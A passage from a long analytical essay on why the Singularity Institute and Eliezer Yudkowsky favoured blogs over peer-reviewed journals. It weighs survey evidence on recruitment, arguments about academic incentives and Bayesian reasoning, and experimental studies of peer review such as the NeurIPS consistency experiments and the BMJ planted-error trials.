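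Seven influences did well on most of the measures. Three were the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. The other four were the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. LessWrong was in a second tier, which scored highly on some measures and much lower on others. However, the survey asked respondents to count the Sequences separately from the site, so neither entry measures the blog's full influence.

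These results support the claim that self-published writing could draw able people into the field. However, Bostrom's work is in the same group of influences, and Rose did not rank the influences within it. "Bostrom's works" includes both his journal papers and *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI, so the survey cannot separate the effect of his refereed papers from that of the book. Most of the influence that respondents reported probably dates from 2015 to 2018, after the book appeared.

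Respondents also described how they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). The most common route was personal contact, at about a quarter of respondents, and another person played at least some part in 36 per cent of cases. School and university classes accounted for only 4 per cent, but Open Philanthropy was somewhat surprised that this was more than Bostrom's work accounted for. Fewer than ten of the 217 respondents therefore began with Bostrom. His writing later influenced many respondents, usually, it seems, after a friend, a website or a group had introduced them to the subject.

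A somewhat larger share of these respondents than of effective altruists in general were introduced through LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, which teaches the same habits of reasoning. The figures for effective altruists in general come from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, an open survey that about ten times as many people took. In that survey, 16.3 per cent had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact and 12.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours. In one of the movement's early surveys, the three main sources were LessWrong, friends and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The blog may have mattered more to people who joined early, but a change in who answered the surveys could produce the same pattern.

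Age is relevant to Vance's point about paywalls. The median respondent to the Open Philanthropy survey was 20 when they first encountered these ideas, and 27 per cent were 18 or younger. Few people of school age can use a university's journal subscriptions, and even fewer look for philosophy papers. A free blog or a piece of fan fiction can reach them, and so, at least in principle, can a free copy of a paper.

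The survey has serious limits as evidence for the years before 2014. The median respondent first met the ideas in 2015, and Open Philanthropy deliberately looked for people who had become involved recently. Respondents also had to judge how their lives would otherwise have gone, and their answers depended on how the question was asked. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named one item from the survey's list as a top influence when asked an open question, then preferred a different item when shown the list. Respondents were also not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funds many people and organisations in the field.

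The survey is evidence that the blog brought people in, but its largest gap is that it covers almost only successes. It could not count the people the blog had driven away for good, because they were not working on longtermist causes in 2020 and were not invited. Even among respondents, the ten of 34 listed items connected with the rationalist community drew negative reactions more often than the others, though some of the ten were very well liked.

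### Papers that people read on websites

Muehlhauser had cited a smaller survey of his own when Vance wrote that she could not think of any informal philosophical argument that a paper had convinced her of. He told her not to generalise from one example. He was gradually asking important people in existential risk reduction how they had come to the field, and many had been "hugely influenced" by Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* or by Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". Vance replied that she was generalising from thousands of arguments she had accepted over the years. He granted this, though all of those examples still came from one person.

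She then asked who these people were. Muehlhauser was still collecting answers and did not yet have permission to share them, but he named two people he thought would not mind. They were Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, and Jason Matheny, who later led the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Both had come to the subject through Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003. Bostrom argues that the future could hold an enormous number of worthwhile lives, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing it matters more than reaching it sooner. The paper is about existential risk in general, and a reader could accept all of it without thinking AI especially dangerous.

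Two examples don't show how common this route was, but they disprove the claim that papers recruit nobody. Another person in the thread had got into AI partly through Bostrom's writings. A third had not come to the subject only through Bostrom's papers but said the papers had greatly increased their interest. Peer review's prestige was part of the reason, but this reader mainly valued the papers' clarity and rigour, and the fact that each could be understood on its own, which they had rarely found elsewhere.

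Yudkowsky's writing put some readers off, and they needed Bostrom to persuade them. In a later online discussion of Vance's list, one commenter recalled dismissing Yudkowsky's ideas for years as "glib and crankish" because of how he wrote, and taking the risks of AI seriously only when Bostrom wrote about them. The commenter added that other people loved the style. But liking the essays on reasoning did not reliably lead people to support the work on AI. Karnofsky enjoyed the style, had read the vast majority of the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, yet he was unwilling to recommend the institute. Another LessWrong reader, who came to the site more for cognitive science and philosophy than for AI, had no clear opinion of the institute before reading Karnofsky's critique and found the critique very persuasive.

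Counting Beckstead and Matheny as evidence for journals and readers of the Sequences as evidence for blogs is unreliable, because the same text often existed in both forms. "Astronomical Waste" was free on Bostrom's website, where people could read it as they would a blog post. They might have been impressed by its argument, its careful style or Bostrom's position at Oxford, none of which required a referee. They might also have trusted it because a journal had accepted it, or read a version that referees had improved. Knowing that the paper persuaded someone does not tell us which of these factors mattered.

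Yudkowsky's two chapters are an even harder case. Muehlhauser counted them as peer-reviewed, but Yudkowsky's website lists both under "popular essays". Muehlhauser himself told Vance that Yudkowsky's papers read like long blog posts and contained very few citations. If the chapters changed people's minds, Muehlhauser could credit their publication in a refereed volume, and Vance could credit their readability and free availability on a website.

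Nobody in the debate had the comparison needed to separate the two. The institute could have asked new arrivals where they had found a paper, whether they knew it was refereed, and whether they would have read it if it had not been. The closest evidence comes from the reader who valued Bostrom's papers mostly for their clarity, which suggests that careful writing mattered more than a journal's approval. But if writing papers forces authors to be clear, as Muehlhauser believed, aiming at a journal could improve a text even for people who never saw the journal.

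The later discussion of Vance's list considered a third kind of publication, the popular book. Its opening post argued that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had done more to spread concern about AI than dozens of papers, through its sales and the reactions it drew from public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. It also suggested that Bostrom might have needed an academic reputation before he could reach such an audience. The example doesn't clearly support either side, since the book reached the public in a way that papers rarely do but drew on a reputation that journals had helped to build.

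### Selection for agreement

Karnofsky saw a drawback in recruiting this way. In his 2012 critique he wrote that the institute seemed to give low priority to engaging its critics, or people not yet convinced, "as opposed to people who are naturally drawn to it". He also thought it too inclined to favour people who shared its preconceptions when deciding whom to hire and whose feedback to take seriously.

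A long series of essays can produce this effect even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people start reading and 200 of them already sympathise with the author's outlook. Forty per cent of those 200 finish the series, but only 5 per cent of the other 800 do.

| Readers | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Find the outlook congenial | 200 | 80 |
| Do not | 800 | 40 |
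| Total | 1,000 | 120 |

Sympathetic readers make up a fifth of those who start and two thirds of those who finish. An author who hears mainly from people who finish will see broad agreement among well-prepared readers and may take it as evidence that the argument is sound, even though much of that agreement existed before they started reading. Referees can be biased too, but an editor sends them a paper they did not choose, and they have to report on it whether or not they like its outlook.

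Karnofsky anticipated the defence that the institute was raising people's general rationality so that more and better support would follow. He answered that if that was the plan, it was even more important to test whether the institute's views came from superior rationality, and he saw no such tests. He thought the Sequences could not serve as one because they were essays *about* rationality, just as enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player would not show that the writer could play. He also worried that the institute explained disagreement by supposing that other people were less rational, a habit that can lead a group to treat each reader who leaves as further proof that it is right.

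Yudkowsky's 2009 essay partly answers the critique, although he wrote it three years earlier. He wanted to teach reasoning in general, keep quiet about his own cause much of the time, and accept that many readers would work on something else. Readers who come for essays on cognitive bias, such as the one who had no clear opinion of the institute, have not selected themselves for their views on AI. They may still have much else in common. A commenter in the thread on Karnofsky's critique found LessWrong unusually hardline on several philosophical questions, such as materialism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and saw this more as a sign that people had turned the questions into a social matter than as a sign of intellectual conviction.

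The critique's reception counts somewhat in the institute's favour. Karnofsky published it on LessWrong, where the reader who reposted this part called it excellent and another called it "harsh but true". A third said its points had long been bubbling beneath the surface of the site. Someone, apparently Muehlhauser, replied briefly that he had already agreed with most of the organisational criticisms before Karnofsky wrote them. LessWrong readers were evidently willing to accept severe criticism of the institute, at least from someone who had read nearly all of the Sequences and liked them.

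## Distrust of academic incentives

A blog could reach more readers than a journal, and reach them sooner, even if referees were excellent judges of an argument. The last of the four reasons for bypassing peer review was that referees are poor judges, because academics have the wrong incentives. Nobody at the Singularity Institute set this out in full, but Vance's list, Muehlhauser's post of April 2011 and several pieces by Yudkowsky together supply an argument in four steps:

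1. Academics get jobs and grants by publishing papers and gaining status among their colleagues.
2. These rewards favour conformity and difficult prose over truth.
3. Referees are academics who work for the same rewards, so they judge papers with the same bias.
4. A referee's approval is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true.

Distrust of academic incentives is a reason to publish elsewhere only if writers outside academia have better incentives, an assumption that supporters of the argument rarely defended.

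### A fence around Friendly AI

Yudkowsky made his sharpest remarks about academic prose in March 2011, in the thread under Muehlhauser's advice on journals. He suggested that a philosophy paper would mainly allow academics to discuss an idea "without losing face". A paper by the philosopher David Sobel prompted the remarks. Muehlhauser had linked it as a major work on what people would want if they were fully informed. Yudkowsky stopped after a couple of pages and said he wouldn't go on without a "human-readable version". He wasn't sure he wanted Friendly AI to become a field where people "garner prestige by writing papers that are hard to read". He wrote that perhaps it made sense to put up a fence and declare that anyone who couldn't write plain English shouldn't write about the subject.

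Several readers disagreed. One had found almost all of the few philosophy papers they had read "remarkably clear and understandable", and didn't see how Yudkowsky could be serious when he cited academic philosophers so often. This reader was referring to analytic philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking universities, and considered continental philosophy a mess. A mathematician found the philosophy of science easy to read and had more trouble with mathematics papers, where the vocabulary is hard because the subject is deep. Muehlhauser found mainstream philosophy much easier to follow than the CEV report, though he said this might be because he read so much of it. Yudkowsky conceded that Bostrom writes clearly and that the CEV report needed rewriting.

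Muehlhauser agreed that Sobel's paper was a bad model and that Yudkowsky had been wise not to finish it. But he doubted that anyone could be kept out of the field. Machine ethics was already becoming a major field, and people would write difficult papers about it whatever the institute did, so a clear one might stand out.

Ignoring badly written papers would also have meant missing any valid criticism in them. CEV belongs to a family of theories that define what is good by what people would want under ideal conditions, and philosophers had published many objections to such theories. Muehlhauser noted that the report did not respond to any of them. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, made a quick search of the literature and found that some of his own objections to CEV matched the standard ones. Excluding papers for their prose would also have been a kind of peer review, with Yudkowsky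 as the reviewer.

### Conformity and fixed conclusions

Vance told Muehlhauser that academic pressure to conform limits what an author can say, often forces awkward wording, and makes universities a poorer place to recruit. She acknowledged that an author can always find somewhere to publish with enough effort. Muehlhauser agreed about content, partly agreed about wording, and didn't understand the point about recruitment. He added that the institute wrote only certain things as papers.

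Muehlhauser also said that many journals were likely to accept the institute's kind of paper and that some already had. He thought *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, might reject an article he had written with Bostrom because it was too philosophical and too short to answer all the common objections. An editor could give both reasons without disliking new ideas. Still, Muehlhauser had few publications to generalise from, and the institute chose to write papers on ideas it thought journals might accept.

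The experimental psychologist who commented on Vance's post agreed that academia selects for conformity but thought this was mostly a good thing because it keeps out most crackpots. Muehlhauser said that famous scientists receive a few supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month. The psychologist conceded to Vance, however, that referees can block a paper or a grant because they dislike the ideas or think the author is working too close to their own research area.

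Another commenter thought the real problem was that journals rarely publish negative results, which pushes authors to exaggerate their findings. That incentive is serious in experimental fields but less relevant to the institute's papers, which had no experimental results.

One commenter who rejected Vance's point about abstracts still allowed that authors may well decide on a conclusion before they have the evidence. Bloggers can do the same. In *The Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky told readers that he had written at length about quantum physics partly to have a very clear example ready for "when it came time to break your allegiance to Science". He was open about having chosen the lesson before he explained the physics, and the lesson could still be true, but working outside a university had not stopped him from writing towards a conclusion.

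### Science or Bayes

*The Dilemma* is one of several essays from May 2008 in which Yudkowsky contrasted the rules of science with Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian assigns each belief a definite probability and adjusts it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. His example in *Science Isn’t Strict Enough* is a screening test for breast cancer. One per cent of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and for 10 per cent of those who do not. Among 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 without it. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 80 in 1,070, or about 7.5 per cent. A Bayesian may not choose a higher figure out of caution or ignore the test because it is inconclusive.

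Yudkowsky thought the rules of science were loose because they let scientists believe any hypothesis that experiments had not ruled out, as long as they tried to test it and accepted the result. At eighteen, he had followed these rules with a theory that consciousness came from loops in time hidden in quantum gravity. He later called the theory stupid, but it made testable predictions, so he could have spent ten years refuting it and still counted as a good scientist.

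Yudkowsky's main example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On the older view, measuring a quantum system collapses its several possible states into one. On the many-worlds view, there is no collapse, and every possibility occurs in a branch of the world that people in the other branches cannot see. Physicists have no practical experiment to tell the two apart. He argued that those who wait for one are following the rules of science, whereas a Bayesian would already prefer many-worlds because its laws are simpler.

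This supports the incentive argument less than it may seem to. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky explained that he was criticising the ideal of science, not academics' failure to live up to it. No "journal editor with a grudge" had rejected his youthful theory. He objected to the demand for an experiment, and philosophy and mathematics journals regularly publish papers without experiments. He also endorsed a comment by Nick Tarleton, who thought it good that the public rules let people raise new hypotheses freely, but a mistake to adopt an equally lax standard in private. Anyone can hold a stricter private standard and still send papers to a journal.

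Academic readers also had objections. Peter Turney, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of science, commented on Yudkowsky's *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (2008) that the "Science" it criticised was essentially Karl Popper's account, which philosophers had since criticised and revised at length. A referee from that field would very likely have made the same point. A sceptical blogger at Rationally Speaking (2010) was drawn to *The Dilemma* because it seemed likely to show why Bayesianism conflicts with scientific practice. The blogger spent about an hour on three of the essays and doubted that they had been worth the time.

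Yudkowsky came closest to the incentive argument in *Faster Than Science*. He suggested that some physicists accept many-worlds only when enough of their colleagues have done so, although the evidence has hardly changed. He argued that each time scientists change their minds for a bad reason, someone has to find an extra good argument to change them back, which makes academic science a "highly inefficient processor of evidence". He blamed some of the delay on people who use academic power to keep a settled debate open, and mentioned the disputes over evolutionary psychology without giving details. He still thought that science reaches the right answer eventually.

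In the same essay he argued that a scientist can know something before the field has confirmed it. Suppose that one of the roughly 4.3 billion equations that fit into 32 bits is correct, and that all are equally likely at first. Raising the correct one to a probability of 10 per cent takes about 29 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes only a little over six more. A scientist who picks out the right equation to test must therefore already have most of the evidence needed to be confident in it. But this holds only if the evidence justifies the 10 per cent. Someone who has made a mistake along the way may feel just as confident, and other people need a way to tell the two cases apart.

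### When one error could be fatal

The argument is strongest where nobody gets a second attempt. In *When Science Can't Help*, Yudkowsky discussed questions that will have large consequences later but are hard to test now. One was cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Borrowing an image from Mike Li, he compared people who want to see a revival before they take cryonics seriously to a patient who refuses to get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital. He ended by noting that human extinction is also a way for a prediction to fail.

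The essay's point extends easily to AI, though Yudkowsky did not apply it there himself. Scientists can get away with careless reasoning because later experiments correct them, and at worst they waste a couple of decades. This works only if they survive their mistakes, and humanity might not survive if the first AI far more capable than people had the wrong goals. People would therefore have to work out the danger in advance from incomplete evidence, and the usual rules of science would be too slow.

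That conclusion seems right as a reason not to wait for a decisive experiment, but a referee can check an argument without one. The institute's own reasoning is also at risk of fatal error. Yudkowsky warned in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* that reasoning without overwhelming evidence is like mathematics, because a single error in a hundred steps "can carry you anywhere". If each step had an independent 99 per cent chance of being sound, all hundred would be sound only 37 per cent of the time. If a referee caught half the errors and the author corrected them, the figure would rise to 61 per cent. Experiments on referees suggest they would probably catch fewer than half, but a long argument about a fatal risk needs even an imperfect check.

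Yudkowsky also defended science's distrust of individual judgement. In *Science Doesn’t Trust Your Rationality*, he called science one of those systems that are "more trustworthy than the people in them". It does not depend on impartial judges, since scientists may be stubbornly attached to their own theories. Credit goes to whoever makes a new prediction that others can confirm, so even stubborn scientists have a motive to risk being wrong. When scientists play politics or nobody replicates a result, science works less well, but it "degrades gracefully". He wrote that letting Bayesian reasoning overrule science was "not a trivial step".

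This is a good reply to the incentive argument, and it comes from the institute's own leading writer. Selfish people can produce reliable results if the system's rules lead them to. Science as he described it relies on experiments, which the institute's arguments mostly lacked. Peer review would have given those arguments at least one check that did not depend on their authors' good judgement.

Yudkowsky was cautious even about Einstein, his best example of success without experiments. Einstein worked out general relativity over several years with almost no new data, mainly by thinking about what form the laws of physics should take. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky pointed out that history records the people who reached an answer first, and he told readers never to forget the famous cases where armchair reasoning failed. He advised against relying on it unless experiments are too costly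 or dangerous, and suggested practising on questions whose answers the reasoner will later learn. Advanced AI may well be too dangerous for experiments, but that danger also limits the opportunities for such practice.

One former member of the community thought it had not been cautious enough. Their essay, *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, argued that the Sequences teach people to prefer thought experiments to real ones, which inevitably leads to errors. The writer wanted researchers to use artificial general intelligence in the life sciences, and contrasted the community's hostility to such work with 100,000 preventable deaths a day. On that view, excessive caution about AI causes deaths, so urgency alone is not enough to decide whose untested reasoning to trust.

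### *Inadequate Equilibria*

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) discusses distrust of institutions more generally, and when someone can reasonably expect to do better than the professionals. He argues that institutions fail in predictable ways. Decision-makers may gain nothing from deciding well, or may be unable to tell which advice is good. Sometimes everyone is stuck in a bad arrangement that no one can escape by acting alone, as with journals. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because hiring committees value them, and the journals remain prestigious because they receive the best work. A young researcher who publishes elsewhere risks their career without changing the system.

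The institute's staff had no academic careers to protect, so they could leave this arrangement with little to lose, which supports publishing elsewhere. But the arrangement mainly explains how journals can stay slow or expensive for decades without losing their authors. It doesn't show whether the journals' referees are good judges.

One of the book's central examples is the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky became confident from reading economics blogs that the bank was making mistakes worth trillions of dollars, and he argued that this could happen because the people in charge had weak incentives. He wrote that real GDP grew by 2.3 per cent after new leaders changed the policy, having previously trended downward. But Japan's real GDP had also grown in 2010 and 2012, before the new governor took over in 2013, so the turnaround was less striking than he made it sound. He may still have been right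 about the policy, but if so, it was because the bloggers understood monetary economics. Weak incentives could explain why a central bank might persist in a mistake, but identifying the mistake required knowledge of economics.

### What a biased referee's approval is worth

Likewise, the bias of referees does not establish that their approval means little. Suppose, with invented figures, that journals receive 10,000 papers with unconventional claims, of which 100 are right. Because the referees dislike such claims, they reject 60 of the 100 papers that are right. They also reject 95 per cent of the papers that are wrong.

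| Papers | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| Accepted | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |
| Rejected | 60 | 9,405 | 0.6% |

Acceptance raises the chance that a paper is right from 1 to 7.5 per cent because, as in the cancer test, a positive verdict is eight times as likely when the claim is true. Rejection lowers the chance only to 0.6 per cent. Acceptance by referees like these is therefore much stronger evidence for an unusual idea than rejection is against it. It would be weaker evidence for a conventional paper, which the same referees might pass too easily. The institute's claims were far from conventional, so if Vance was right about conformity, their acceptance would have been all the more impressive.

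The example assumes that referees can, to some degree, tell correct papers from incorrect ones. If they accepted 5 per cent of each, their approval would be no evidence that a paper was correct. Their accuracy has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from what academics gain by publishing.

A bad incentive to publish also does not show that refereeing makes a particular paper worse. An author who exaggerates to get published does so before any referee sees the manuscript, and can exaggerate just as easily in a preprint. Referees have different motives. A jealous rival, such as the psychologist described, may block a good paper but will also look hard for its mistakes. To show that referees do harm, Vance would have needed to compare drafts with the published versions, which she did not do. In the one case Muehlhauser described from his own experience, review improved his two book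 chapters.

### Incentives outside academia

The institute depended on donors, many of whom gave because they thought AI was dangerous. An employee who came to think the danger was small would have had reason to worry about the institute's income, while few professors' salaries depended on whether AI was dangerous. This doesn't mean the staff were insincere, but most academics who publish for the sake of their careers are sincere too, and critics of academic incentives still distrust their work.

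Bloggers also have followers. One reader of *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* commented that "Eliezer says so" is strong evidence for anything. The reader still did not accept many-worlds but said their estimate of it had changed greatly, largely out of respect for Yudkowsky's reasoning. Another asked Yudkowsky why he kept trying to start a cult if it bothered him when people accused him of doing so. Yudkowsky had not discouraged the combative mood, having closed *The Dilemma* by warning that readers who looked for a way out of the choice he posed would "get shot down in future essays".

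The blog left its critics' comments visible. One reader commented that most people think they are too smart to need the constraints of science, and that most of them must be wrong. People on a forum can gain status by raising a good objection as well as by showing loyalty, though the author usually has a larger audience than the critics.

Yudkowsky suggested in *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* that people who lose their trust in the sanity of those around them become better at judging strange ideas on their merits. Robin Hanson, an economist who blogged alongside him, replied that the effect varies widely, making some people more rational and others more deluded. He argued that the experience is therefore common among both the most rational and the most irrational people. Giving up on academic approval could likewise free some writers to follow an unpopular argument but deprive others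 of the people most likely to tell them it is wrong.

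## What experiments show about peer review

Both sides in this debate made testable claims about referees. Vance thought refereeing was strict and badly run, and Muehlhauser listed reviewers' bias and journals' aversion to novelty in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. Commenters on his post replied that referees improve papers and keep authors honest. One paraphrased a conference speaker's much stronger claim that authors who hadn't passed peer review almost certainly couldn't pass it.

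Medical editors have run experiments on their referees for decades, and one of the main machine learning conferences ran two large ones in 2014 and 2021. If the previous argument were right that academic incentives make a referee's approval nearly worthless, referees in these experiments should have done little better than chance.

### Two committees and the same papers

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the programme of NeurIPS, a conference that then accepted a little under a quarter of its submissions. They sent about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees, and the authors answered both sets of reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examines the data. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with five times as many papers, without telling the reviewers that any had been duplicated. *Has the Machine Learning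 Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees considered | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Acceptances by the two committees together | 87 | 401 |
| Share of these that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |
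| The same share if committees chose at random | 73.8% | 77.3% |

The last three rows follow from the counts. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, a total of 401 acceptances. In 203 of these, the other committee rejected the paper, so about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. The 2014 result is almost identical, but the sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence think the true share could be between just under 40 and just over 60 per cent.

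In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15 per cent for a paper that one committee rejected. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. That is a lot, but random decisions would have led to about three quarters being rejected, so the committees were clearly responding to something in the papers.

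These figures show that the conference speaker was wrong. Different reviewers in the same year would have accepted about one in seven of the rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence also looked for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had since appeared at other venues, many of them well regarded. A rejection is weak evidence that an author cannot pass peer review, and rarely submitting anything, as was the case with the Singularity Institute, is even weaker evidence.

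The 2021 chairs asked the people who had run the committees why their decisions differed, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers on which they disagreed. In 48 per cent of the responses, the paper was a borderline case. If borderline cases count as agreement, the committees disagreed on 16 per cent of all papers instead of 23 per cent. In other cases, experts genuinely disagreed about the value of a contribution. Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. These last cases matter most to a reader who treats acceptance as assurance that a paper is sound, but Beygelzimer and colleagues don't count them separately.

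Authors may have distorted the result slightly. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, presumably because they thought the other copy was lost.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. NeurIPS selects a few papers for talks or special mention, and in 2021 the two committees made 54 such selections in total but agreed on only three papers. If the conference had accepted only papers selected this way, each committee would have rejected 89 per cent of the papers the other accepted. Muehlhauser had advised newcomers to start with less prestigious journals. If highly selective journals are similarly arbitrary, that supports his advice, although he didn't give this reason.

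### Agreement and accuracy

After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in scores came from opinions particular to each reviewer. They did not think conferences should try to remove all of this variation. Two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is always rejected.

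"Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review: Revisiting the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment" compares reviewers' scores with the papers' later citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, there was no significant correlation (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced, the correlation was weak (0.22). The paper's conclusion was that the reviewers could identify poor papers but were bad at identifying good ones. The figure for accepted papers may understate the reviewers' judgement, because those papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Citations also measure attention, and a paper can be cited often because it is wrong.

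Medical editors put less weight on agreement between referees. Robert and Suzanne Fletcher, who reviewed the research in *The effectiveness of journal peer review* (2011), report that referees of the same manuscript generally disagree. But the disagreement is useful if the editor chose, say, one referee for knowledge of heart failure and the other for knowledge of clinical trials. They add that two votes are far too few to settle anything statistically, and that an editor would need at least six even if every referee voted the same way.

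### Machine learning conferences by 2026

As far as the recent literature shows, nobody has repeated the NeurIPS experiment at that scale since 2021, because it means reviewing hundreds of papers twice. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) tries to estimate the same disagreement from public records, using 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. A statistical model separates the part of each score that a paper's reviewers share from the part that varies between them, then simulates two committees. They disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, close to the NeurIPS figures.

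Huang found no robust trend in how arbitrary ICLR's reviewing was over those years, although submissions grew from 489 to 11,663 and many researchers believe that growth has made reviewing more arbitrary. With the simulated committees fixed at two reviewers, disagreement rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year, but roughly two thirds of the rise came from changes in which papers their authors withdrew.

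These are exploratory estimates in a preprint by an independent researcher, and the model somewhat underestimates how often committees disagree. When Huang checked it against the NeurIPS papers that authors had not withdrawn, it predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent. One likely reason is that reviewers read each other's comments before settling on a score, so some of the agreement in the public data comes from discussion.

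Reviewers have also begun to write with AI. Huang cites a 2024 estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially altered between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the sentences in reviews at four AI conferences. The figure for ICLR 2024 was 10.6 per cent. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the share is probably higher now, but Huang could not afford to extend the measurement to later years. These figures do not show whether the altered reviews were worse. The use of AI also complicates any future measure of consistency, because two committees that consult the same model might agree more often without judging papers more accurately.

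### Finding planted mistakes

Medical journals have measured how many errors referees catch by deliberately inserting errors into papers. Consistency experiments can't measure this, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Richard Smith, then editor of the *BMJ*, reported in *Time to open up the black box of peer review* (1997) that no reviewer in the same experiment had found more than five of the errors and 16 per cent had found none.

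Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 *BMJ* reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 per cent of the major errors. Some reviewers took a course or used a teaching package between papers, but this training made little difference.

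The reviewers were better at catching the most important error. Each paper described a trial in which the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, which can ruin the comparison. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed this out, against fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not. Referees who find a fatal flaw may not bother to list the others, so a count of errors probably understates how useful referees are to an editor.

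Journals normally use more than one referee. If each independently finds 30 per cent of the errors, two will find 51 per cent and three will find 66 per cent. The real gain is smaller because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Still, two such referees would catch nearly as many errors as the single referee in the earlier example of a hundred-step argument, who caught half. With only one referee at the *BMJ* rate, that argument would have only about a 50 per cent chance of being sound.

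A checklist may help more than experience does. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared ordinary review of 119 reports of clinical trials with the work of 119 beginners who had never refereed such a report. The beginners used an online tool covering nine points, such as whether the authors had changed the trial's main outcome. On average, they judged 6.39 of the nine points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the usual process. The points concern whether a report is complete, which is easier to put on a checklist than whether its conclusion is true. General training has helped less. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of it and concluded that it may slightly improve referees' ability to detect errors.

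### New ideas and unknown authors

Muehlhauser's claim that journals dislike novelty has some support. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) looked at research articles from 2001 in all fields and counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1 per cent, but recognition came late, and they tended to appear in journals with lower citation rates than expected. The study covers only published papers, so it cannot show whether prestigious journals had rejected the novel ones or never received them.

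In an experiment on grant proposals rather than papers, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers at a medical school to score. The most novel proposals received lower scores than their other qualities would predict. The researchers were also harsher on proposals close to their own specialism. If philosophers behave similarly, an institute with unusual ideas might do slightly better with a referee from a neighbouring field.

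In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers could mark a paper as different enough from the usual submissions to have a major impact. The two committees agreed much less about this than about quality, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.55 respectively. The impact ratings had a small but significant correlation with later citations (0.16), while the quality scores had none. But reviewers could still miss important work, as they did with one rejected paper that went on to collect more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

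The same reviewers received written guidance that would have counted against most of the Singularity Institute's output. Its quality criteria included whether a submission was a complete piece of work or "merely a position paper". A referee who followed this guidance could reject an essay like the CEV report without disliking new ideas.

An institute whose main author had no university post might also worry about prejudice against outsiders. Experiments that hide authors' names from referees have had mixed results. In the trial by Godlee et al., the odds of recommending rejection were about half as high among reviewers who did not know who the authors were, although the margin of error included no effect. Fletcher and Fletcher mention an economics journal where hiding the names made referees more critical. In another study they cite, 42 per cent of referees identified the authors or their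 institutions. These results do not isolate how referees treat someone with no academic position, so Muehlhauser's complaint about bias remains plausible but unproven in the institute's case.

### Manuscripts before and after review

A 1994 study by Goodman and colleagues supports the commenter who said that review improves papers. They compared manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine* with the published versions, rating each on 34 aspects of how well it reported the research. Fletcher and Fletcher, who worked on the study, say that 33 of the 34 improved. The largest gains were in discussing limitations, in not generalising too far, in giving the margin of error and in the tone of the conclusions. The weakest manuscripts improved most.

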